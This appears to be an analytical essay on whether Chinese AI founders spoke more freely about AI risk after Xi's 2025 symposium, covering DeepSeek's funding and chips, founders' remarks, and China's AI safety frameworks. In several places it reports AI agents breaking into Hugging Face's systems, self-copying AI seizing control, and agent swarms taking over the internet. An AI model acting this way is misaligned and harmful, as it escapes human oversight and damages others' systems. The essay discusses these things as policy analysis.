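In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, summoned two co-founders of Manus, chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country. The Financial Times reported this, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

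The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reported that the two co-founders could still travel within China and that Meta said the deal complied with the law. In April, the authorities ordered Meta to undo the purchase. By late May, according to TrendForce, the founders were considering raising about US$1 billion from outside investors to buy the company back.

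None of these accounts connects the travel ban with anything Xiao or Ji had said in public. The dispute was about who would own Chinese technology and talent. Still, other founders could learn that officials might restrict their travel during a review, and that moving a company to Singapore did not put its founders out of reach. Founders who already feared offending officials had one more reason to be careful, including in what they said publicly.

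### Investors and the state's stake

The Information's March 2025 article also reported that the government of Zhejiang province had begun screening potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. It attributed this to two people who were not its sources on travel.

The screening had little effect on DeepSeek at that point, because it wasn't looking for money. Liang was also wary of investors with government links, since he thought a connection to Beijing could make it harder to win users abroad. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder in no rush to make money* based this on a Wall Street Journal report, which also said that the state-owned Bank of China had offered the company a cheap loan.

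DeepSeek began seeking outside capital in April 2026. Liang was the largest backer of the round, as Jiang and Chen reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip*. In May several outlets had expected the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a state fund for the chip industry known as the Big Fund, to lead the round. The Next Web's *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* took this as a sign that DeepSeek was becoming a state-backed national champion. The state investor in the published lists is instead the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund.

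The round closed in mid-June 2026 and raised more than 50 billion yuan, about US$7.4 billion. The sums are easy to get wrong, because Chinese counts large amounts in *yi*, units of 100 million. Sinocism (2026) published the Chinese and English figures side by side, and they agree with those in TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026):

| Investor | Chinese figure (yi yuan) | Billion yuan | Approximate US dollars |
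|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 200 | 20 | 2.95 billion |
| Tencent | 100 | 10 | 1.48 billion |
| CATL | 50 | 5 | 740 million |
| JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital, each | 30 | 3 | 440 million |
| National AI fund | 10 | 1 | 148 million |

These add up to 45 billion yuan, so other investors presumably supplied the rest. Liu's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* gives Liang's registered capital of 5.1 million yuan as US$746 million, but the correct figure is about US$746,000.

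A stock-exchange filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun helps to estimate the size of the state's share. It disclosed that a fund in which the company's subsidiary had invested paid 2.90 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265 percent in DeepSeek. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion*, calculated that this valued DeepSeek at 350.88 billion yuan. At that price, 1 billion yuan buys about 0.29 percent. A source of Jiang and Chen put the valuation at about 400 billion yuan, at which 1 billion yuan would buy 0.25 percent.

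The national fund got stronger rights than Tencent, which invested ten times as much. Most investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, and they cannot sell for five years. These investors have no votes in DeepSeek, according to Sun (2026). The national fund bought its stake directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time, according to the trade publication Capacity, which cited The Information.

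The fund holds less than a third of one percent of the company, so it cannot outvote Liang, and nothing in the reported terms gives it a say over the company's public statements. But the stake makes a state body a voting shareholder in a company whose founder had wanted to keep such investors at a distance. Liang may have accepted the investment as a modest concession to gain official goodwill, or the fund may have insisted on it. Neither side has explained the arrangement.

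The Information reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek was also considering a share sale in Shanghai in 2027, although Liang reportedly postponed the plan after someone leaked his remarks to investors. A listing there would give the authorities another source of leverage over the company, as Ant's case had shown.

### Chips

DeepSeek needs large numbers of advanced chips to train its models, but US export controls limit what it can legally buy from Nvidia, the leading American supplier. In August 2025 three people told The Information that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei's chips, after the Chinese government had pressed local companies to use domestic hardware. In April 2026 The Information reported that DeepSeek's next large model, V4, would run on Huawei's latest chips.

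DeepSeek had also given Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks in preparing their products for a new model, while the US chipmakers Nvidia and AMD got no early access. Reuters reported in *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* that it could not establish why. An analyst suggested that this was part of a government strategy, which is plausible but unproven.

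DeepSeek used American hardware despite the pressure. In December 2025 The Information cited six people who said the company was developing its next major model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips smuggled into China in breach of the US export ban.

Liang's leaked remarks to investors in 2026 also suggest that he was at least partly a willing partner of the government, though a founder talking to investors has little reason to complain about it. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he bought from Huawei mainly to support a domestic industry. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analysed the minutes, concluded that he saw value in aligning with Beijing on technological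 independence.

The state could still punish an AI developer by limiting its access to computing power. Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint, according to the state-owned outlet Yicai, cited by Reuters. A developer that relies on a national champion for scarce chips, and perhaps on officials overlooking its other purchases, could face worse than a fine if it fell out of favour. Nobody has reported that officials tied DeepSeek's chip supply to what it said about AI, so the link to speech is only an inference about what a careful executive would fear.

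### Closed borders and talk at home

A defender of the loosening thesis can fairly reply that most of these controls are meant to keep skilled people and technology in China and have nothing to do with opinions. US companies were offering AI researchers pay in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that it was "hardly surprising" that China wanted to stop its talent from leaving. There was also a precedent for the fear that Washington might have an executive detained. A government with these worries could restrict travel and still let the same people argue about AI danger inside China.

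There is some evidence that this happened. In November 2025 Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, spoke publicly about AI's "dangerous" effects on society. Thorbecke (2025), in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, thought his warning worth hearing partly because it touched on a subject that Beijing had spent years trying to suppress. If the media instruction was still in force, either officials had approved his remarks or the instruction didn't cover the occasion. It was evidently not a complete ban on discussing the harms of AI.

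Travel controls can limit discussion of AI risk without banning any of it. Much of the discussion of catastrophic risk is between researchers from different countries, often at conferences. A Chinese specialist who needs approval to attend has to explain the trip to an official, and may prefer to stay home. Foreign researchers can still visit China or call, but the specialist has less chance to hear what other developers have found or to say in person what worries him about his own company's models.

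## What did the founders in the room say about AI risk before and after?

If the symposium made it safer to talk about the dangers of AI, the founders who attended should have noticed first. They had just learned that they were in favour with the leadership, and several of them built AI systems or sold the chips, robots and security software used with them. Most had also spoken about AI before the meeting on 17 February 2025, so their earlier and later remarks can be compared.

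### What wider latitude would predict

Wider latitude should have left four traces:

- The founders would speak about AI risk more often than before.
- Their remarks would get sharper, either by moving from fraud and lost jobs towards catastrophic risk or by finding fault with the way officials handle AI.
- They would bring the subject up themselves, and not only when an official meeting called for proposals.
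- Officials would not punish them afterwards.

More talk about risk from the founders after the symposium would prove little by itself, because AI improved so quickly in 2025 and 2026 that nearly everyone discussed its risks more. It therefore helps to compare them with AI executives who were not there. The lack of a punishment is informative only if a founder said something officials might dislike.

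The remarks fall into five classes: catastrophic risk, misuse (fraud, hacking, data leaks and other smaller-scale harm), jobs, market excess (too much money chasing AI) and optimism. Some belong to two.

Six attendees and two of Alibaba's current leaders are too few for statistics. One pointed question at a forum can change the result for one man, and famous founders speak far more often than the press reports. The comparison can show a large shift, such as several founders starting to warn of mass harm within a year of meeting Xi, but it would miss a small one and cannot show what they told officials in private.

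### Ren Zhengfei on self-copying machines and lost jobs

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, offers the clearest comparison because he took questions at the same kind of event before and after the symposium. He spoke in October 2024 and November 2025 at forums Huawei held for winners and coaches of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university students.

Ren had already discussed the dangers of AI in January 2020, when he shared a stage at Davos with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who warned that governments and companies would soon know people better than they know themselves. According to the transcript, Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei and Yuval Noah Harari at Davos* (2020), Ren recalled that people's greatest fear in his childhood was the atomic bomb, and that nuclear technology later gave them electricity and radiotherapy. He concluded that there was "no need to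 panic about AI today" because it could not do as much harm as the bomb. But he agreed with Harari that there should be rules on what people may research. When the moderator asked about autonomous weapons, he said he was not a military expert.

Ren also told the Davos audience that The Economist had cut a sentence from an article of his because the editors thought it would start a discussion. In that sentence, he had asked what would happen if semiconductors were integrated with genetics. He agreed to the cut at once. He told this story nine months before Jack Ma's speech in Shanghai, so at least some of his caution is older than the crackdown.

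At the October 2024 forum, four months before the symposium, a participant from France asked how to push forward the frontier of research. Ren brought up Harari's books and then asked, "If AI can recreate itself, what will happen to humanity?" He said he did not know, but he did not expect it within 30 years. Without being asked about danger, the head of a company that designs AI chips had raised the loss of human control in front of foreign guests. He said less about employment. He thought companies should promote technology and that balancing society was "a problem for governments to solve", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Huawei's Ren Zhengfei*.

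Ren's first prominent remarks after the symposium appeared on the front page of the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, on 10 June 2025. *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research* (Schneider, 2025) translates the interview. Ren called AI perhaps humanity's last technological revolution, apart from nuclear fusion, and added "No need to worry". He was reassuring readers about competition with the United States, not about AI danger, because he went straight on to list China's advantages in young people, power supply and communications networks. When the reporters asked what private companies needed from the state, he named the rule of law and markets.

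In November 2025 Ren met the student programmers again, this time in Shanghai, and a coach asked him about artificial general intelligence and the jobs it might replace. Ren said AI had already taken over about 30 percent of software engineers' workload and that the share could reach 60 or 70 percent. He proposed giving laid-off workers education vouchers and turning empty schools and factories into training centres. He also said, "We can't push unmanned systems too fast, because social structures must remain stable." He left anything more than 20 years away to sociologists and anthropologists, and said Huawei looked three to five years ahead. The full exchange is in Geopolitechs' *Huawei boss Ren Zhengfei’s Latest Remarks on AGI, Quantum, Talent, Compute*.

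Ren had clearly become more specific about jobs. Different questions don't explain the change, because a Swedish participant had asked him about jobs in 2024 and he had called the effects "a societal issue". A year later he was recommending policies and a slower pace for automation, at a time when the government was promoting automation. This is some evidence that executives had more freedom to speak, although he justified the slower pace by the need for social stability, an argument officials also use. He moved the other way on catastrophic risk. In 2024 he had asked what would become of humanity, but in 2025 he left such questions to others.

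### Qi Xiangdong's yearly warning

Qi chairs the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin and sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, China's top political advisory body. Its members submit proposals each March, when they meet alongside the legislature in what the Chinese press calls the Two Sessions. By March 2025 he had been a member for three years, as China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025) noted, so speaking publicly about security risks was part of his role well before he met Xi.

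On 1 March 2024, before that year's session, Qi told reporters that AI created three kinds of threat. First, it made fraud and data theft easier. Second, it favoured hackers over defenders, because people who could not write code could now launch attacks. Third, it was becoming a weapon, and he spoke of "killer robots" that could identify targets by themselves and conceal where an attack came from. He also wanted organisations to spend more than 10 percent of their IT budgets on security, according to Global Times' *China to accelerate integration of cybersecurity and AI to deal with risks* (2024).

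He gave his views to Global Times again on 4 March 2025, fifteen days after the symposium. In *AI development calls for 'AI+ security'* (2025), he warned of data leaks, fraud using faked faces and voices, and code defects and backdoors in open-source models. He said most institutions were careless about how they deployed large models. The gravest danger he described was a "cyberattack explosion", in which an attack on AI built into infrastructure sets off a chain reaction and disrupts public services. He asked for mandatory security rules for large models.

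In 2025, Qi no longer mentioned autonomous weapons but added infrastructure to his concerns. Both come close to catastrophic risk because either could harm many people at once, but Qi discussed them as problems of hostile use and never suggested that a model might escape human control. If anything, his 2024 remarks were more alarming than his 2025 ones.

Qi spoke again on 29 April 2025, at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou, when local governments and hospitals were rushing to adopt DeepSeek's models. He said that users "may become overly dependent" on AI when making decisions, and that hackers could influence what users did by feeding a model false data. The Star's *Relying on AI carries risks, cybersecurity expert warns amid China’s DeepSeek craze* (2025) presented this as a warning against the national mood, but he risked little by saying it. The next day the cyberspace regulator announced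 a three-month campaign against harmful AI services, and Qi's company sells the protection he was recommending.

### Pony Ma and Wang Xingxing

Pony Ma's most serious known remark about AI also came before the symposium. In August 2023, in the preface to a Tencent report on its social responsibilities, he wrote that AI might raise human well-being to a new stage "but could also inflict huge pain" through radical change. He did not say what kind of pain, which could mean anything from lost jobs to something much worse. Regulators had fined Tencent's payment arm just a month earlier, so a founder could evidently write this even soon after his company was penalized.

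South China Morning Post's *Tencent boss Pony Ma wants to develop AI tech* said at the time that Chinese scientists and executives had been less vocal about AI's dangers than Western ones because China was trying to catch up. A few months earlier, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a statement that called the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority. If the effort to catch up kept Chinese executives quiet, an assurance about property rights and bank loans would have done little to change that.

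Afterwards Ma's reported remarks were mostly about business. At Tencent's annual meeting in January 2024, he told staff that the company had caught up in AI and was "at least" not too far behind, according to BusinessLIVE's *Tencent chief says gaming business under threat, catching up in AI* (2024). At the annual meeting on 26 January 2026, he criticized a phone that Tencent's rival ByteDance had launched with ZTE, with ByteDance's AI assistant built in. He objected on privacy grounds to tools that record a user's screen and send the recording to the cloud, which he called "extremely unsafe" and irresponsible, according to Sing Tao Headline's *马化腾指腾讯AI发展要稳扎稳打 「用户不一定喜欢全家桶」* (2026).

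Wang Xingxing of Unitree was an optimist before the symposium and remained one. In April 2024 he told the Chinese outlet Titanium Media that humanoid robots would transform every industry within his lifetime. The introduction later added to ChinaTalk's translation, *Unitree CEO on China's Robot Revolution*, places both Wang and Pony Ma in the front row at the symposium.

In November 2025 Wang spoke at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, on the same stage where DeepSeek's Chen Deli talked about AI and the social order. Wang said, "I'm optimistic about humanoid robots", and described them as a more realistic goal than nuclear fusion or Mars colonies. The difficulties he described were technical, such as the shortage of good training data for robots, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025).

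Wang gave his first interview to international media in July 2026. *The Robots Cometh* (Campbell, 2026) describes a half-ton walking machine he built that carries a pilot and can knock down walls with its fists. If officials did require DeepSeek to clear its interviews, they either did not require the same of Unitree, another Hangzhou company, or approved Wang's interview.

His later speeches were on similar topics. On 20 August 2026, he told the World Robot Conference that robots might manage about 80 percent of tasks in unfamiliar places within two to three years. Global Times' *Humanoid robots may reach 'ChatGPT moment' in about two to three years* (2026) reported that he saw the main obstacle as the small error that remains when a robot reaches for an object.

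Unitree's clearest warning came from the company itself and was about financial risk. Unitree had listed in Shanghai on 19 August 2026, and its shares rose 460 percent on the first day. In October it cautioned investors that its shares were trading at 388 times earnings, against an industry average of about 40, and that demand and the technology were both uncertain, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robots’ ‘ChatGPT moment’ could come by 2027* (2026). Like other disclosures to investors, this warning does not show how free the founder felt to speak.

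For these four attendees, the most telling remarks on either side of the symposium are these:

| Founder | Before 17 February 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ren Zhengfei, Huawei | October 2024, student forum: "If AI can recreate itself, what will happen to humanity?" (catastrophic risk) | November 2025, student forum: "We can't push unmanned systems too fast" (jobs) |
| Qi Xiangdong, Qi An Xin | March 2024, before the Two Sessions: "killer robots" (misuse, close to catastrophic risk) | March 2025, Two Sessions: "cyberattack explosion" (misuse, close to catastrophic risk) |
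| Pony Ma, Tencent | August 2023, company report: AI "could also inflict huge pain" (unspecified) | January 2026, staff meeting: screen recording is "extremely unsafe" (misuse) |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | April 2024, interview: robots will transform every industry (optimism) | November 2025, Wuzhen: "I'm optimistic about humanoid robots" (optimism) |

No founder in the four pairs moved towards talking about catastrophic risk after the symposium. Ren moved away from it, and Pony Ma may have too, depending on what he meant by pain. If greater latitude to speak had produced a large shift, it should have appeared in at least one of these pairs.

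### Lei Jun and the leaders of Alibaba

Lei Jun of Xiaomi at first seems a better example of the symposium influencing what a founder said about AI risk. He is a deputy in the national legislature, and in March 2025, less than three weeks after speaking in front of Xi, he proposed tougher action against the use of AI to fake people's faces and voices. His proposals the year before had included training more AI specialists, so he had moved from promoting AI to warning about its misuse.

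A simpler explanation is that Lei already had a grievance about AI fakes before he was invited to the meeting. During the National Day holiday in October 2024, Chinese social media filled up with videos in which a faked version of his voice swore and insulted people, and he publicly asked users to stop. The government had also published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content in September 2024, so he was supporting a policy already under way.

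Jack Ma said in August 2019 that he did not see AI as a threat. He was debating Elon Musk, who worried about machines outgrowing people, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and he looked forward to a working week of about twelve hours. He was also enthusiastic about AI in his December 2024 speech for Ant's anniversary. In April 2025, after his rehabilitation, he told staff of Alibaba's cloud business that technology should serve everyday life as well as grand ambitions. Ma was optimistic about AI both before his fall and after his return, so he had not been holding back a warning before the symposium.

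The two men who now run Alibaba said more about risk, but they discussed a market bubble rather than catastrophe. Joe Tsai, the chairman, told an HSBC investment summit in Hong Kong in March 2025 that he could see the beginnings of a bubble in data centre construction, mainly in American spending. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, told analysts in November 2025 that he did not expect an AI bubble in the next few years. Two months earlier, at Alibaba's cloud conference in Hangzhou, he had set a long-term goal for the company that went beyond artificial general intelligence to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

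These are prominent remarks, not a full record of what Lei, Ma, Tsai and Wu have said, so any of the four may have mentioned catastrophic risk elsewhere. But the remarks show that Alibaba's leaders felt free to disagree in public about investment, as one would expect if the symposium had given entrepreneurs more latitude on economic matters and changed nothing on other subjects.

### Occasions and penalties

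Most of the attendees' later remarks on risk came on occasions the state had arranged. Qi and Lei made theirs at the Two Sessions, and the summit where Qi spoke in April was also an official event. The People's Daily ran its interview with Ren in a place it normally reserves for senior Party officials, and Table.Media's *Trade war* (2025) interpreted the interview as messages he delivered with Beijing's blessing. Two later warnings came outside such settings, but neither concerned catastrophic risk. Ren warned about automation at his own company's forum, and Tsai warned about data centres at a bank's conference.

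The founders spoke most freely about large-scale harm before the meeting. Ren brought up self-copying AI unprompted in October 2024. Pony Ma's sentence about pain in 2023 was also unprompted, although it appeared in a report on Tencent's good works. Tencent had started that series of reports after setting aside 100 billion yuan for social causes, half of it for Xi's "common prosperity" campaign. This is evidence against the prediction that founders would bring up the dangers of AI more freely once they were back in favour.

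The attendees who had mentioned danger kept appearing in public. Qi spoke at the Two Sessions in March 2025 and in Fuzhou eight weeks later, and Ren was answering foreign students' questions in November. This fits the prediction that nobody would be punished for speaking, but it is a weak test because none of these men accused officials of ignoring a danger. Ren came closest to criticising policy, and he did so in terms of stability. Their experience gives little idea of what would happen to a founder who did accuse officials.

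The guest list is better evidence, because Ren, Qi and Pony Ma had all said something uncomfortable about AI between 2023 and 2024 and were still invited in February 2025. Whatever officials thought of these remarks, they had not held them against the speakers. Founders could therefore talk carefully about AI risk and keep official favour even before the symposium, and those who followed each other's careers could have worked that out without any new signal from Xi.

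### Executives who were not invited

Zhou Hongyi, who was not at the symposium, gave much the same warning as Qi in the same week of March 2024. Zhou runs the cybersecurity company 360, which he and Qi founded together, and like Qi he was a member of the political advisory body. He planned to propose security standards for large models at that month's Two Sessions, and he warned that AI could "even be used as a weapon" against a country's political and national security systems, according to China Daily (2024). Both men sold security products and could make proposals as members of the advisory body, which explains their warnings far better than the symposium invitation that only Qi later received.

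Zhou's company continued to discuss AI risk after the symposium. Hu Zhenquan, the president of its security business, said at Wuzhen in November 2025 that large models had brought new dangers of data leaks and malicious misuse (Fan, 2025, *Security of large models crucial to bolster AI application*). His remarks were milder than Zhou's earlier ones. Qi's warnings had also become milder by 2025.

Developers of large language models are a more relevant comparison for DeepSeek. Zhipu, a Beijing company led by Zhang Peng, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below it. A Chinese developer could therefore join American competitors in committing to manage catastrophic risk nine months before Xi reassured entrepreneurs at the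 symposium.

In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University brought together several of China's leading AI developers in Beijing for a conference called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated about half of the transcript, and in that half the company speakers talk almost entirely about technology and competition. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, thought that models might become self-aware and that the possibility was worth exploring. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said that the American model Claude already wrote 95 percent of the code for its own project, which he took as a sign that AI was learning to improve itself. He treated this as an engineering matter and expected gradual change. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, mentioned fear only to argue that people must not let it stop progress.

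Zhang Bo, an elderly and much respected computer scientist at Tsinghua, was the only speaker in the translation who dwelt on the danger. He said people were afraid that AI might surpass them and become a new kind of subject in its own right. He said developers had to consider alignment (making an AI system's goals match human ones) and governance, though he doubted that humans, who can be greedy and deceitful, were the right standard for machines. He may have been able to spend his closing remarks on the danger because he had no company to promote or investors to reassure.

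Another speaker at the conference, Lin Junyang of Alibaba, hinted at what was awkward to say there. When the moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would lead the world in AI within three to five years, Lin called this "a dangerous question", because one was not supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion, and then put the chance at 20 percent. He was half joking, but he felt social pressure to be optimistic about China's prospects, and someone who said that the whole enterprise might end badly would face the same pressure.

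Kai-Fu Lee, who heads the AI company 01.AI, was more direct the following month. On a state broadcaster's programme on 4 February 2026, he predicted that AI able to do 90 percent of human tasks would arrive within two or three years. He also argued that safety needed an engineering approach, with safety mechanisms independent of the model. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Li, 2026) summarises his remarks. Lee told young people not to fear AI, but none of the attendees' remarks after the symposium came as close to the technical problem of keeping a powerful system under control.

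The plainest warning about catastrophic risk came in November 2026 from Yao Shunyu, the Tencent scientist who had discussed self-improving AI calmly in January. Speaking in Hong Kong, he said that AI models' hacking abilities, and soon their abilities in biology, would become strong enough to do real harm. He said every company that releases open models, in China or elsewhere, had to take this seriously, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Giám đốc khoa học của Tencent cảnh báo*. Days earlier, Tencent had released its open model Hy4 after removing from the training data material on how to exploit software flaws. The company acknowledged the risks of "advanced cyber and biological capabilities" in a statement.

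The symposium seems a weak explanation for Yao's warning, even though Pony Ma attended. Yao gave the warning 21 months later, and he was a former OpenAI researcher who joined Tencent only in 2025. Moonshot AI, whose founder was not at the symposium, had also limited the hacking abilities of its newest model a month before Tencent did. Two much more recent developments reached companies whether or not their founders had attended. The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) linked Tencent's release to a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks around the world. Xi had also by then spoken publicly of AI slipping out of control, at that year's World AI Conference, as DigiChina's *Forum* noted.

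## Did the symposium or the Party's own statements on AI risk make room?

Chinese executives may decide what to say about AI risk based on what the Party says about AI, rather than how warmly it treats private business. Once Xi or a government body has described a danger in public, an executive can describe it in similar words, and an official who objected would be objecting to the Party line. If so, the symposium mattered little, because its readout did not mention AI. Repeating official language offers only partial protection, though. Jack Ma quoted Xi twice in his 2020 speech, but this did not protect him when he used the quotes to support an attack on regulators.

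If the symposium gave founders more latitude to discuss AI risk, the change should have begun in February 2025, mostly among those who attended, and at least a few of them should have gone further than officials had. If official wording mattered more, executives should have spoken about risk soon after new official texts appeared and kept to the subjects those texts covered, whether or not they had met Xi.

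### What officials said from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted a long decision on reform that also called for a system to supervise and regulate "AI safety". The Chinese word, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told China Media Project that when the Party used the word about AI, it had mostly meant ideological security and political stability. The decision and the official explanations of it tended to group AI safety with large-scale industrial safety, which he thought was closer to Western usage and "more tied to potential catastrophic risks". A month later, Sheehan wrote in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that the subject had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still entangled with geopolitical competition. An executive could now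 say that AI needed safety regulation, but the decision did not specify which disasters he could mention.

A more specific text, the first AI Safety Governance Framework, followed in September 2024, five months before the symposium. This official but non-binding guidance came from standards experts under the national internet regulator. Its list of risks included the possibility that AI might copy itself and try to seize control from humans, the most extreme danger that people in the field discuss.

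On 25 April 2025, less than ten weeks after the symposium, Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders. He told them to "improve systems and mechanisms for AI regulation" and to "firmly retain the initiative" in both developing and governing the technology (translated by Cowhig, 2026, in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). According to the official account, he also called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. These statements made it safe to say that AI could produce emergencies, as long as the speaker also wanted China to lead.

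The second version of the framework came out in mid-September 2025 and was much more detailed. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote its main additions:

- **Weapons.** The drafters described a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", which terrorists might obtain through AI. They advised developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training.
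- **Open weights.** Open models would make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", and a flaw in one could spread to everything that people build on it. Sheehan and Singer called this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these risks, but thought the proposed remedy, better assessment of how flaws spread, unsatisfying.
- **Loss of human control.** Humans should "retain the final decision-making authority", with "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.
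- **Jobs.** AI would bring "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

After this, a company like DeepSeek could say that its own open models might help criminals and cite a framework written under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework was still not binding, and no leader had personally endorsed it. Its acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei, whose founders both attended the symposium, so a company that repeats an official phrase may have helped to write it.

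Xi himself addressed AI risk on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Ul Khaliq (2026) noted in *China’s Xi calls for ‘secure, controllable’ AI as competition with US grows* that Xi had never attended the conference before, though China had hosted it since 2018. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked how people were to "get along with thinking machines". He called for laws and "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Much of this repeated the study session of the year before, but he now said it on live television, in front of foreign guests.

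In the same speech Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He did not say what a developer should do when openness and control conflict, as when a model is capable enough to be dangerous if misused. A Chinese executive could quote him in favour of either releasing or withholding such a model.

Two months later, Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit on 24 and 25 September, Xi and President Trump agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a way to alert each other to accidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' texts side by side. In the Chinese text, the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", and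 there will be a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House text is almost the same but has "super intelligence" in place of AI. Trump now uses that term for AI in general, so the talks were not specifically about machines cleverer than people. China's Foreign Ministry said it respected the American wording, according to a China Media Group report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026), but the Chinese text kept the usual term. At the White House, Xi again said that AI must stay "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

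The incident channel could eventually affect what companies disclose. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. He thought a likely trigger for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as agents built with OpenAI's models had recently done to the AI platform Hugging Face. Under such a rule, a Chinese developer would have to report failures to officials, though not necessarily to the public.

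### Human control or Party control?

Sceptics doubt that these statements are about catastrophic risk. They read "control" as the Party's control over information and society, and think an executive who repeats the phrase is promising loyalty. The best evidence for this is an article that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 in the internet regulator's magazine. His greatest concern was that "hostile forces" would use faked videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against the political system. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* concluded that he saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

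Chen also wanted tighter Party control of AI, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), which contrasted his article with the American debate about AI escaping human control. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the outlet that Beijing was making clear to both Chinese technology companies and foreign rivals that it would never trade political security for an international safety agreement. China's binding rules also support the sceptics. Sheehan and Singer found that the main motive for those rules so far had been control over politically sensitive content, and they wrote that the Party feared AI escaping "human—and therefore the party's—control".

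But political control cannot explain everything in the texts. A circuit breaker stops a machine, and would do nothing about a faked video already online. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an explainer on the 2025 framework, considered extreme risks one of its most important additions, and his examples included "AI evolving uncontrollable behavior". An update of 14 September 2026, the day after Chen's article appeared, went further. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the update's drafters wrote that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. They added that the technology's speed and direction might "exceed human anticipation and control".

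Even Chen's article discussed technical risks. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he said that AI was making it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems and attack infrastructure, and he called for a national platform to monitor risks and provide early warning.

Officials seem to mean both things, and the two fit together, since a Party that wants to control everything important has reason to fear a machine that nobody controls. The ambiguity helps an executive, who can discuss keeping a model under human control as an engineering problem, while officials can take it as a statement of loyalty. He could even say that the rules were lagging behind, since Chen himself wrote, according to China Daily, that AI was outpacing existing laws and becoming harder to regulate. He would have much more trouble blaming particular officials for the delay,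 or saying that the Chinese state itself might misuse AI.

### American warnings and the official reply

Chinese officials showed another limit on discussion of AI risk in September 2026, when they attacked people who were warning about some of the same dangers. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the US company Anthropic, published an essay calling on leading developers to slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. The heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. But Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, and asked the US government to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

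The Chinese government and state media replied quickly. On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China Daily, also state-owned, accused the American executives of a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. Later that week, Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) said the executives' real motive was market dominance, since their companies were still building new models and preparing to sell shares.

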